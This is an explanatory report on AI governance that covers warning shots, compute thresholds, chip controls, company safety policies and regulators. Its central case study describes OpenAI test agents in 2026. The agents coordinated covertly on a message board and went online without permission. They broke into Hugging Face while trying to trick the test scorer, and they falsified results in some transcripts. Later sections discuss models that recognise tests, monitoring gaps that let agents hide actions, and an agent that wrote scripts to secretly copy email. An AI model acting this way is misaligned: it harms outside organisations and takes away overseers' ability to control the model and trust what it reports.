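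Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, doubt that people would draw the right lesson from a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, gives the example of a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. The disaster would then speed up the development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. They acknowledge that this view may be too cynical.

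*Warning shots for AI existential risk* cites COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, as a case of enormous harm that didn't lead to adequate prevention. The essay also observes that crises tend to help policies that are ready and look easy. Even someone who expects a crisis to create the political will to act therefore has a reason to draft laws and build monitoring equipment beforehand.

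Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, rejects counting on disasters. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she calls it a fantasy of "easy, free support" and finds it awful to hope for the harm one is trying to prevent. A commenter on the post added that major accidents usually follow a series of ignored warnings, and that people grow more used to a fault each time nothing terrible happens.

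A warning could also be convincing but come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets a high standard for a convincing warning: more than half of policymakers should want to stop AI development. It adds that humanity might pass a point of no return without realising it, while everything still seemed to be going well.

Others think no disaster is necessary. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that people already care about the danger but aren't paying attention or don't understand it. If so, milder incidents, job losses and public statements could be enough. A different essay, also called *Warning shots*, is less hopeful about attention, because political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may not agree on what happened.

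Both sides could accept that some alarming incident is likely. They disagree mainly about step 4, whether people would understand the incident. A 2026 incident provides some evidence on that question.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents in the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

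| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders in charge don't know about the message board |
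| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack and could tell that AI agents were involved, but in its disclosure it described the language model behind them as "still not known" (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for some access credentials to be cancelled and heard that they already had been, according to Willison's later post, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Attributing the attack therefore depended on OpenAI investigating itself and admitting what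 it found.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published the results on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others were looking for answers to particular tasks, or for passwords and computers that the group could use.

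Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat, but their reasoning included a mistaken prediction that the scorer would detect it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they predicted, so the attack on Hugging Face earned them no extra points.

In more than 7% of the transcripts that the investigators studied, agents had deliberately put false results in the record. These were small trials that a reader could easily spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Agents trying to deceive their supervisors would have been much harder to notice, which matters when judging how well the warning chain worked.

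### Competing readings of the incident

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Part of the evidence is that models had sometimes been rewarded in training after getting around their restrictions, which can strengthen the habit. If OpenAI is right, stronger barriers would not fix the whole problem.

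IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on management, emphasising the warning signs that staff missed. OpenAI's own account supports this reading. The company already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

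Some people object to calling the agents rebels. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful comparison with humans that hides more important issues. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, speaks of "significant loss of control" in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. These descriptions are compatible, since a system can escape control while only pursuing a test score.

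The practical lessons people drew are harder to reconcile. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf told the BBC that other companies should strengthen their defences, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. Willison thought the attack made the strongest case yet that unequal access to AI models was making software harder to secure. His conclusion favours wider access to capable models, while others called for slower development. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares' fear that people will take opposite lessons from the same event, though nobody used the attack to argue for abandoning caution.

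Outsiders can't easily settle which reading is right, because OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the signs in May and June, and the terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until that happens, developers keep considerable power to define both the risks and the terms on which others examine them, as *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) argues more generally.

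### What the companies changed

OpenAI took expensive steps after the attack. It locked away the model chiefly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company was also moving resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer.

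OpenAI also now requires staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule requires a pause when staff are unsure, so a warning can work even before anyone understands what it means.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. It had just disclosed that its own models had broken into real organisations during tests, so the Hugging Face attack may not have been the main reason for these steps.

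The reaction went beyond training schedules. A public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, drew attention to the speed of AI development. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) quotes this forecast and reports that he called for a more cautious pace, stronger safeguards and more cooperation. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

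For these companies, all five steps happened. This is better evidence for warning shots than anything available when Elmore wrote, and the attack didn't have to kill anyone to serve as a warning. However, OpenAI said that it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the abilities of Astra, its next model, so it might have slowed down somewhat even without the attack.

The changes also didn't prevent another escape. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had already reported researchers' view that better security alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents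 became more capable.

The second pause began quickly, which supports the case for warning shots because it suggests that OpenAI had learned something in July. But the lesson was narrow. Both pauses gave the company time to repair its defences and then continue, which is much less than the halt that Barnett and Scher want or the long delay in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Governments also reacted, mostly with voluntary measures.

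### Would a quieter incident have done the same?

OpenAI's record before the attack provides a comparison. Staff saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the tests were still running on 19 July, nearly eight weeks later. OpenAI halted training within weeks of the public attack on an outside company. The comparison is rough because the later behaviour was also more serious. But the early signs came from the same kind of behaviour, and they failed at step 4. People noticed them and knew that AI agents were responsible, but the information didn't reach the leaders who could have understood its importance.

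Other incidents came to light only because the most conspicuous one prompted people to look for them. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity after July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure in July covered tests dating back to April. If none of these events had become public, it is hard to see what would have forced either company to change course.

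A company that is looking for problems can find and disclose even one that is hard to notice. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI thinks that training the model to resist malicious instructions may have caused this. An agent that had run the scripts carefully might have left much less evidence to report.

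Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to produce a warning. It knows AI well, noticed the intrusion and published an account within days. A small hospital might have recorded the same attack as ordinary crime, and the chain would have stopped at step 3. Even specialists can find attribution difficult. After agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI in October, Epoch couldn't confirm for itself which model was responsible and had only the word of the company running the experiment, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026).

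### False alarms

People can also blame AI for something it didn't do. In November 2026, separate failures disrupted American air traffic, banks and Microsoft's email. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* that the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News he believed the cause was "the SI", meaning superintelligence. According to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), Mullin relied on a technology expert he wouldn't name and offered no technical evidence.

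Investigators and the companies pointed to more ordinary causes. They linked the air traffic failure, which led airlines to cancel more than 18,000 flights, to the installation of a router. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Microsoft also denied that AI agents were involved, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026).

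False alarms matter because AI probably causes only a small share of technical failures. Suppose that AI agents cause 2 of every 100 large outages. If officials blame AI for 80% of those and wrongly blame it for 10% of the others, they will blame AI for about 11 outages and be wrong about roughly 10 of them. A government that used emergency powers each time would soon lose public support for them, while one that had learned to ignore such claims might dismiss a real case.

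### When a model can recognise a test

Developers would prefer to get warnings from tests, before anyone is harmed. But if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the results show only how it acts during tests.

Running more tests doesn't solve this. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 1% of real situations. If it behaves the same way in tests, 300 independent tests have about a 95% chance of catching the behaviour. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 26%. If it recognises all of them, the chance is zero, however many tests the developer runs.

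The Hugging Face agents reasoned about how the test worked, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". They misjudged the scorer, and their efforts to satisfy it led to a very visible attack. A model that reasoned correctly about its evaluators could instead leave a clean record with nothing to investigate.

Test results are also easier to explain away. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to break into computer systems during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means that behaviour can change so much between settings that a good result in one is weak evidence about another.

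Developers can make tests more realistic or watch models during real work, where there is no test to recognise, but monitoring also has gaps. In October, METR and Redwood reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control was still falling behind AI capabilities.

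## Will a few developers and chip suppliers remain the points of control?

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running in its own tests. If a criminal had been running the same model on rented computers abroad, OpenAI's monitoring would have raised no alert, and its staff would have had nothing to switch off. Monitoring by developers therefore depends on a point of control, and so do several other measures:

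- Under a licensing law, developers need permission before they train or release a powerful model. Officials can supervise ten large companies this way, but hardly ten thousand small ones.
- A compute threshold applies a rule to every model whose training takes more than a set number of operations, the single calculations that a chip performs. It misses any dangerous model that takes fewer.
- Company commitments bind only the companies that make them.
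- Chip tracking, in which governments record who holds AI chips and where, helps only if dangerous AI needs many specialised chips in places that inspectors can find.

### Why AI hardware is easy to find

Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The factories that make the most advanced chips need lithography machines from a single Dutch company. Most of the chips end up in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce.

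Cost also keeps the number of developers small. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander puts the cost of training the latest open-weight models at more than $100 million and considers a future where models cost $10 billion in 2030.

Ordinary hardware is a poor substitute for specialised AI chips. Alexander reports that the largest successful training run on chips in scattered locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could take over that many in secret.

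Governments have begun to use these bottlenecks. According to Alexander, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to check who their customers are, certify how well those customers guard the chips, and let an outside laboratory test the chips' performance.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note, however, that to check compliance with an AI agreement, states would have to inspect known data centres and also rule out hidden ones and large scattered collections of chips.

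### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have already evaded chip controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

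Controls also failed at one of the few chip manufacturers that were supposed to be easy to monitor. The think tank IFP reports that Taiwan's TSMC made more than three million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in breach of US rules. Regulators can use a supplier as a point of control only if it knows whom it is supplying.

This is strong evidence against controls that one country imposes on another, since Chinese officials have little reason to catch people who smuggle chips into China. It is weaker evidence against a joint system with inspectors on both sides.

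### How far behind open models are

A developer can withhold a dangerous model, but someone else may soon release a similar one for anyone to download. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months and 8 points on its capabilities index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap hasn't been closing. The lag may also be longer than four months, because the leading models have recently gained about 15 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes roughly six months.

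The lag is longer for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cyber tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier. If that pattern holds, a company that withholds a model because of its hacking skills delays the spread of those skills by about half a year.

Once people have downloaded a model, most of the usual controls no longer apply. Nobody can recall it or force them to keep its safeguards. Chip tracking doesn't help much either, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

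But open releases could stop. Most open-weight models come from China, and Alexander doubts that companies will keep giving their models away if training one costs billions. The Chinese government could also ban open releases, and under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would both end the training of new open-weight models after 2030. The spread of capable open models therefore depends on a few companies too, and the lag could lengthen quickly if they stopped releasing them.

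### What cheaper training does to a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Estimates of how fast this efficiency improves differ widely, so it is worth comparing two rates. If efficiency rises by a factor *r* each year, then

operations needed after *t* years = (operations needed today) ÷ *r*^*t*

Suppose a law requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that training a dangerous model takes that many today.

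| Years after the law | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years, a developer could train the same dangerous model with about a ninth of the threshold amount of computing power at the lower rate, or a thirty-sixth at the higher one, and wouldn't need a licence. The cost falls even faster because, by Alexander's figure, computing power also gets about 30% cheaper each year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $5.4 million in two years at the lower rate and $1.4 million at the higher one.

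Parliament could lower the threshold every year to keep up. But each reduction would bring in more developers, many of them training models for harmless purposes, and the regulator would no longer be dealing with a few large companies. A law could instead cover only the biggest spenders, however many operations they use. That would keep the regulator's job manageable but let smaller developers build the same dangerous model without a licence.

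Fixed compute thresholds already sort models badly. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and it scored 148 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took about eleven times as many operations and scored 150. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered GPT-5 but missed Kimi K2.5. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed both but covered xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations and scored 147. These scores are too close to rank the three models with confidence, and Epoch marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

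Comparisons like these can't show the yearly rate of improvement, because developers differ too much at any one time. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and took less than a seventh as many operations to train. Some developers may also train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which saves operations that the estimates don't count.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, developers with little hardware would fall further behind than the table suggests, and a fixed threshold would last longer.

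### Computing power after training

A threshold based on training also ignores how much computing power people use afterwards, when they can let a model work on a problem for longer, run many copies of it, or give it better supporting software. About 1,200 agents used the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack, and no one could have told from the number of operations used to train their model how many copies were working together.

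Using models this way is quickly becoming cheaper. Alexander says the price of a given amount of AI output falls by about 98% a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $20,000 next year and $400 the year after.

For now, heavy use of a model takes a lot of chips, which gives regulators another point of control. A cloud company can see that a customer has rented thousands of chips, even if someone else trained the model years ago. Governments that want to limit large swarms of agents may therefore do better to watch the companies that rent out chips than to set a threshold for training.

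### How many chips could stay hidden?

The 98.5% of existing chips that the United States and China could supposedly find under Plan A is Alexander's figure for the AI Futures Project's estimate. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, points out that its main text uses a different one. After a year of checks, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. The search has four steps:

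1. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, and their suppliers declare what they sold. Analysts from many countries compare the lists.
2. Within a year, the governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.
3. About 1% of sales remain untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Half of this computing power turns up in data centres that analysts find on satellite images.
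4. The governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

Even a small hidden share would be a lot of hardware. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the scenario's world has about 280 million. 1.5% of that is 4.2 million, about twice as many as China had in total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's median estimate.

The plan expects a secret project to get less than that. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. This is an 80% range, and it assumes that the American government enforces the deal competently.

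Their estimate of about 10% for a secret project reaching expert level undetected by 2040 depends on several assumptions:

- The project has about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, or less.
- It can't use the legal expert-level AI systems for its research, because monitors would notice.
- It learns of few better algorithms, because the deal steers progress towards bigger computers instead.
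- Nobody discovers a radically more efficient kind of AI that needs little hardware.
- The deal begins before AI systems have automated much of AI research.

Much depends on slowing algorithmic progress. If efficiency kept tripling every year and the secret project shared in the gains, it could make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips in about three years. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would need less than two. It could then train a model as capable as the best ones before the deal. It would still have to advance from there to expert level, but would have most of the 2030s to do so.

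Plan A also makes this slowdown harder by making nearly all AI research public, because anyone running a secret project could read it. In the discussion under the announcement, a podcast host quotes Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, as accepting that transparency alone wouldn't slow algorithmic progress enough and that most of the slowdown must come from regulation.

Another reader in the same discussion expects researchers to publish an algorithm so efficient that AI could become superhuman on modest hardware. He would prevent this by restricting who may teach or publish advanced methods. One of the plan's authors answers that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Secrecy also wouldn't restore control over the hardware, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could run it on a few hidden chips, and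 neither could check on the other.

### The first dangerous system and all the later ones

The evidence supports the point-of-control assumption much better for the first AI system with a dangerous ability than for later systems with the same ability. The first will probably come from one of the few developers with the most computing power, since open models lag behind and training on scattered hardware works only on a small scale. There could be exceptions, because a narrow skill, such as designing one kind of toxin, might not need a very large model. But regulators are probably right to watch the biggest developers.

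Later systems are much harder to control. If open models typically trail closed ones by as much as they do in hacking, an open version will appear within about half a year. Even if companies stopped releasing open models, training would keep getting cheaper until hundreds of organisations could afford it.

How much this matters depends on the danger. If an AI system could seize power or escape for good, controlling the first such system is essential, because one failure could let it do so. But that is enough only if people learn from that system how to make later ones safe or how to defend against them. Controlling the first system does less to prevent misuse, because a terrorist can wait for a cheaper copy.

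Company commitments and outside evaluators inside the leading companies can therefore achieve much of their purpose even if a few developers and chip suppliers remain the points of control for only a few years. A permanent ban on models that help people make viruses has to reach every developer who could train one, so it assumes that control will stay concentrated, which is already becoming less likely.

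A licensing law that no longer reached later developers would lose most of its benefit. Licensed companies would still take precautions, but everyone else would be as dangerous as without the law. The law would be worse than none if officials mistook the list of licensed models for a list of all dangerous ones and stopped looking for others. It could also do harm if the cost of licences drove customers to unlicensed models with weaker safeguards.

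### What temporary control is worth

Supporters of hardware controls can reply that a delay is useful even if control doesn't last. Suppose a hacking skill reaches open models six months after the first closed model has it. A hospital that can repair its software in four months, with help from the closed model, would be ready in time. A hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment would not, but the delay would still cut its exposure from 24 months to 18.

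The reader who wanted to restrict publishing thinks delay is valuable even without Plan A's programme of alignment research, because it gives people more time to think of a solution that nobody can foresee now.

Others in the discussion want to extend the delay by making the hardware scarcer. One proposes that the United States and China destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. He thinks that if the agreement later failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. He also believes that most hidden chips would wear out after about five years.

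A critic of this proposal replies that a pause brings much less benefit if people don't use AI for useful work during it. One of the plan's authors thinks the proposal might be as good as Plan A but raises a different problem. With huge legal data centres on both sides, a secret project with 100,000 chips would give its government little advantage. If nearly all other AI chips were gone, the same project might give that government a large advantage, especially after a decade of better algorithms.

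## Will regulators function and governments want to act?

Governments could know where every AI chip in the world is and still prevent nothing if the officials in charge lacked the authority, skills or will to act. Licensing laws and chip tracking depend on working institutions, and so, less obviously, do some voluntary company commitments.

### From a rule on paper to a change in behaviour

Suppose a country forbids companies to release any AI model that could help an amateur shut down a power grid. Before a company behaves differently, five things must be in place:

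1. Legal power. Some agency can demand tests, block a release or impose a fine. If the law covers only releases, the agency can do nothing about a model that the company uses internally.
2. Staff and expertise. The agency employs people who can judge whether a test result means what the company claims.
3. Access to information. The agency finds out about the model and its test results, which usually only the company has.
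4. Willingness to enforce. Officials are prepared to act against a rich and popular employer, and their political superiors let them.
5. Compliance. The company obeys, either because it agrees with the rule or because breaking it would cost more.

The law can collapse at any of these steps. A company that cares only about money will break it if

gain from breaking the rule > fine × chance that the agency finds out × chance that it then acts

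Suppose a violation carries a $1 billion fine, and regulators have a 30% chance of discovering it and a 20% chance of then acting. The expected fine is $60 million, so a company that would lose $100 million by delaying its model would release it anyway. If either chance is zero, no fine is large enough to deter the company.

Regulators may find it harder to get expertise on AI than on most products. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that regulators need the resources to act early and on a large scale, because by the time they fully understand a danger it may be too late to intervene. They also doubt that officials can manually check an AI tool that many organisations use. Regulators may have to rely on imperfect automated checks, and would then need engineers as well as lawyers.

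### The help that Anthropic expected

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, didn't seem to depend on governments, because the company was promising to restrain itself. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026, explaining in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it had always thought the strongest safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be beyond any single company. It had hoped that by the time its models needed them, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help.

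The safety measures depended on regulators functioning and governments wanting to act, and this assumption proved wrong. Anthropic says that governments moved slowly and that politics turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. People also found the company's evidence less persuasive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

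The old pledge was also weaker than many readers believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that its escape clause about less careful competitors made every commitment conditional in principle. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

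Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could either replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic is in the lead. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
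- Everyone else is careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it. The second condition is also hard to meet. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of meeting it (an invented figure), all four will do so only about 41% of the time. The conditions may matter soon, because METR estimates that the recent speed-up at Anthropic is close to a doubling.

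Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. The old policy gave a company a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, because it might then have had to pause. They also think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. But eleven other companies have published similar policies, and some may copy Anthropic's weaker promises without its new risk reports. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

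That judgement is too harsh, since both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work after the Hugging Face attack, though no pledge clearly forced them to. But they chose when to stop and when to resume. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If they are right, a voluntary pause of any length depends on governments almost as much as a law does.

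### A voluntary accord

The US government's most visible answer to the summer's incidents came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists what each company agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor models during training and use
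- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which reviews the audits and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the White House's accord with the AI industry "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

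Under the accord, companies do nearly everything a regulator would otherwise do. They employ the experts, hire the auditor, receive the findings and decide what to do about them. This may work well in a company whose directors are worried about safety, but it won't restrain other companies, and it doesn't apply to developers who haven't signed.

The accord now has deadlines, at least. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees should also meet by then. Once the deadlines pass, outsiders can ask each company whether it met them. A company that falsely says it did might be breaking existing laws against deceiving customers.

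### Investigations under existing laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating AI labs. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the inquiry became public one day after the accord. In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, each more than 50 pages long. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November it had not brought a case against either company. But Anthropic had already warned investors that the inquiry might be expensive and lead to changes in the design of its models, so an investigation can influence a company well before any fine.

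A lack of expertise may still hamper the inquiry. In September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said records showed the AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. OpenAI says its agents took dangerous actions that no human directed. An agency that accepts Ferguson's reading would look for the person who gave a bad instruction, and might leave the training that produced the behaviour unchanged.

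California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

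The case shows how much an investigator depends on the company for information. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested these claims. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that it has dealt constructively with the state and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

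The penalties may be too small to matter. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which is about what OpenAI's median researcher used in AI agents each day in October. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change how OpenAI works, which would probably affect the company more.

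Even so, by suing OpenAI, California has shown that it is willing to enforce its laws at some risk to itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted most of $366 billion in venture capital, and that half of that funding was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The funding helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Two days after the lawsuit, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that had apparently got into banks, according to a Reuters report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

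These authorities could act within months, without waiting for a new law, because they already had legal powers, lawyers and the right to demand documents. But consumer law is not well suited to preventing catastrophes. It is strongest against a company that breaks its safety promises, so cautious lawyers might advise companies to promise less.

### New laws and their starting dates

The European Union has legal power over the most capable AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose models, the broad kind behind chatbots. Days earlier, the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay has little effect on the regulation of catastrophic risk, which falls mainly under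 the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules are in force, and their effect now depends on whether the Commission has the staff and the will to enforce them.

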